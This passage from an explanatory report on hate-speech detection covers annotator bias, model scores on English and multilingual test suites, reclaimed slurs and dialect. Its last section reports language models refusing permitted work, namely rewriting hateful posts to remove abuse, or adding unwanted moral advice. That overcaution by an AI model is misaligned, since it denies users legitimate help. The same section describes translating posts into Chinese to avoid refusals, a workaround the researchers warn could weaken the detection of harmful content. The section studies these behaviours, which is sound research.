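Among the human annotators, 900 of 1,950 pairings (46%) showed a statistically significant difference. Teenagers and young adults generally saw less hate than other annotators, while middle-aged and older people saw more. With the model, only 65 pairings (3%) showed a difference. In the 36 pairings where both people and the model showed one, the correlation between the intensities was only −0.1.

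The model's labels were more uniform, but not necessarily accurate. Without a persona, Solar matched the human labels only 66% of the time. When many people label a dataset, some of their biases cancel out, whereas one model can repeat the same mistake throughout. The experiment measured how labels changed with the persona, so it provides little evidence about biases in the labels a model gives without one.

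Models can also help write a word list. In the Mexican survey of young people's slang, ChatGPT merged spelling variants and proposed definitions, some of which it made up. A builder could check a model-written list the way Ranasinghe and colleagues checked their Sinhala search words, by counting how many of the posts found with each word are offensive.

### High scores on English tests

Current general-purpose models do very well on English functional tests. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash on the 3,728 cases in *HateCheck* (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, 2026). All four models scored between 95% and 97% on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful cases caught and the share of harmless cases left alone.

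The four systems tested in 2021 correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the suite's harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. Reclaimed slurs still caused errors in 2026, when GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. Of those 13 errors, 8 involved reclaimed slurs. But when Wang and Song compared only sentences that were identical except for the group named, most differences in wrongful flags disappeared. For these models, simply naming a group is no longer much of a problem, at least in English.

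Several older detectors still have that problem. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested hate speech detectors on text written by language models, and all but one did badly on sentences about gay people. Perspective flagged 595 of these sentences, and 508 of those were harmless. One harmless sentence that detectors flagged began "Gay people are awesome".

Wang and Song found that models missed hate against some groups more often than others. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech, but it classified the version about women as dislike of one individual.

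Wang and Song then added *HateCheck*'s own definition, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, to the prompt. The gap for women shrank slightly, possibly by chance. Hy4's gap for immigrants, whom the definition does not mention, grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. A list of protected groups in a prompt can therefore fail as a seed list can, by leaving out people its writer didn't think of.

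These scores would probably be lower on real posts, as Tonneau and colleagues found with public classifiers. The models may also have seen *HateCheck* in training, because it has been public since 2021. The best model that Li and colleagues tested was right 73% of the time on indirect remarks that had hurt young people.

### Prompted models against trained classifiers

Prompted models beat classifiers trained for the task in some comparisons but not in others. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) found that large language models did better than older kinds of classifier on tweets in English, Spanish and Urdu. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by then, had F1 scores of 87 in English, 85 in Spanish and 75 in Urdu, where Qwen 2.5 did better.

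*When Does Hate Transfer?* reports the opposite for 14 languages. Small language models trained on labelled posts beat all the models that worked from instructions alone. But such training can teach a model to rely on accidental clues in a dataset, which may not help on other data.

A better prompt can close part of the gap. *xList-Hate* (2026) replaces the single question of whether a post is hateful with a checklist of narrower questions. In models with at least 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), this improved results on every dataset tested.

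### Five systems in eleven languages

Results are more uneven outside English. In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues published a test of whether moderation systems react to what a message does or only to its wording. They illustrate the difference with sentence pairs from *HateCheck*. "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you" both contain "queer", but only the second is an attack. Another pair uses the same swear word to praise an idea and to insult women. They also made up an example in which the same sentence, "Don't tell your mum about our chats", is harmless from an older sibling planning a surprise present but alarming from an unknown adult writing to a 13-year-old.

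The test itself compared two sets of sentences in each language, without matching them one to one. The first had 882 to 973 harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as friendly mentions of a group, casual swearing and replies that quote hate to condemn it. The second had 138 to 145 hateful sentences without a slur, swear word or explicit insult. Sabadin and colleagues took both sets from *HateCheck* and its multilingual version, in which the Hindi sentences are in Latin letters, as people often write Hindi online. They tested five systems:

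- the HurtLex word list, without its most common words, which flags any sentence containing a listed word
- a toxicity classifier trained in 14 languages
- a small version of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters
- a larger version of Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion parameters
- PolyGuard, with 7 billion parameters

For the last four, they calculated the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen hateful sentence higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. The word list has no scores, so they used its balanced accuracy, the equivalent for yes-or-no decisions.

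They compared each result with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers, who had labelled the same sentences when researchers built the suites. A system fell short if it scored worse than those speakers by more than chance would explain. This standard adjusts to the difficulty of the sentences in each language.

| Language | Native speakers | PolyGuard | Larger Qwen3Guard | Small Qwen3Guard | Classifier | Word list |
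|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Dutch | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| English | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| German | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Hindi (Latin letters) | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Italian | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
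| Mandarin | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Polish | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Portuguese | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 fell short. Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, where the standard was low because native speakers had labelled 55% of the harmless sentences hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch.

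The word list was no better than guessing. It caught some of the hateful sentences, but largely because they named gay, Black or disabled people, and it flagged harmless sentences for the same reason.

In nine of the languages, the larger guard models each averaged 0.81, compared with 0.58 for the older classifier. In Arabic and Hindi they stayed near chance, although PolyGuard's training data included both, and in Hindi the older classifier did better than any guard model. Greater capability therefore widened the gap between the best and worst languages, from about 0.2 for the small Qwen3Guard to about 0.3 for the two larger models.

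### When few wrongful flags are a bad sign

A system that cannot read a language may flag very little in it, which makes its false positive rate look excellent. The table gives both kinds of error for three of the languages:

| System and error | English | Arabic | Hindi (Latin letters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list, harmless flagged | 53% | 4% | 0% |
| Word list, hate missed | 61% | 100% | 100% |
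| Larger Qwen3Guard, harmless flagged | 26% | 29% | 20% |
| Larger Qwen3Guard, hate missed | 9% | 63% | 77% |
| PolyGuard, harmless flagged | 61% | 69% | 57% |
| PolyGuard, hate missed | 1% | 16% | 40% |

HurtLex's Hindi words are in the Devanagari script, so the list matched none of the Hindi sentences. It therefore missed all the hate in Hindi, though it would look perfect if judged only by wrongful flags. All three guard models also flagged a smaller share of harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, but missed more hate. PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi.

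Some difference between languages will appear by chance. If a system wrongly flagged exactly 10% of harmless sentences in each of ten languages, tests with 100 sentences per language would still show an average gap of 9 points between the highest and lowest rates. Sabadin and colleagues checked for this and found that, for the two larger guard models, the gaps in wrongful flags across all eleven languages were no larger than chance would produce. The gaps in missed hate were much larger, at 69 points for the larger Qwen3Guard, compared with about 24 expected by chance.

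Developers built the guard models to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, so the test used them outside their intended task. It did not include a general-purpose model with a definition of hate speech in its prompt, so the results don't conflict with Wang and Song's. Results could be worse in languages with far less text than Arabic or Hindi.

Two of the three researchers, Sabadin and Harding, founded Tuteliq, a company that develops software to detect harmful behaviour in online conversations, and the third, Kingston, advises it. They tested none of its products, and the sentences and models they used are public, so others can repeat the test. But the company stands to gain from their argument that systems should look for harmful behaviour instead of words, and their test provides no evidence that such a system would do better.

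### Reclaimed slurs and dialect

The evidence on reclaimed slurs is mixed. Chance and Chang tested eight language models, four of them built for moderation, on 300 English posts from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026). Each post contained a slur for Black people, women or gay men, and was labelled by at least five members of the relevant community. The models agreed poorly with the majority label, with kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. Agreement was lowest for the n-word, where nearly every model did worse than chance.

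About 59% of the posts used slurs in a reclaimed way, so labeling every post reclaimed would be right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better than that, and only when the prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

Definitions helped some models and made others worse. Chance and Chang added to ShieldGemma's policy a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, and the model's F1 score for reclaimed posts rose from 45 to 64. The average probability of a violation that it assigned fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the model became more likely to miss real attacks.

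Davidson (2025), in *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Davidson gave models a hate speech policy and simulated social media posts that varied in their use of slurs and in who appeared to have written them, then compared the models' decisions with those of 1,854 people. The larger models' decisions were close to people's, but biases remained, especially in smaller models. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* applied the same method to GPT-4o and found that the model recognised norms about who may use a reclaimed slur much as people did.

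Information about the author may explain much of the difference. Davidson's models were given information about who had written a post. In Chance and Chang's data, annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt for the models described only the task. But older models often failed even with that information. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) reports that three models had F1 scores of 39 or less on slurs used by group members, even when the prompt identified the author as a member, though worked examples improved their judgements.

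Models also differ in how they weigh a slur against the rest of a sentence. According to the Annenberg School for Communication at the University of Pennsylvania, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence calling the group "great people", while other systems gave more weight to the sentiment. Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Data in languages other than English is only beginning to appear. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) describes a competition to detect reclaimed slurs in Italian, Spanish and English tweets. The organisers had few examples of reclaimed slurs.

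The recent evidence on dialect is less direct. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six models favored standard English when continuing a text written in African American English. The study did not ask them to moderate posts, so it does not show whether this preference leads to wrongful flags.

### Refusing to rewrite hateful posts

Language models can also make mistakes by refusing to help remove abuse. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, nine models wrongly refused to rewrite hateful and offensive English posts, or added unwanted moral advice, in 3% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

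Refusals depended on the group a post targeted. Posts about nationality had a share of the refusals 1.63 times their share of all posts. The ratio was 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology, and only 0.81 for gender and sex.

They then tested five of the models on posts in French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean. Refusals were most common in Spanish, where Gemma 2 refused more than 40% of the posts, and least common in Chinese, where GPT-4o mini refused 0.44%. Political ideology was the most over-represented category in every language except German, where it was race and ethnicity. The datasets came from different sources, so language may not have caused these differences. Another language model classified the responses as refusals or not, and its labels matched those of human checkers only moderately well.

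The researchers avoided most refusals by translating English posts into Chinese, having GPT-4o mini rewrite them, and translating the results back. On one dataset, this reduced the refusal rate from 11.8% to 1.1%. They suspect the models refuse less in Chinese because the models are worse at recognising unsafe Chinese text, and they warn that the method could also weaken the detection of harmful posts.
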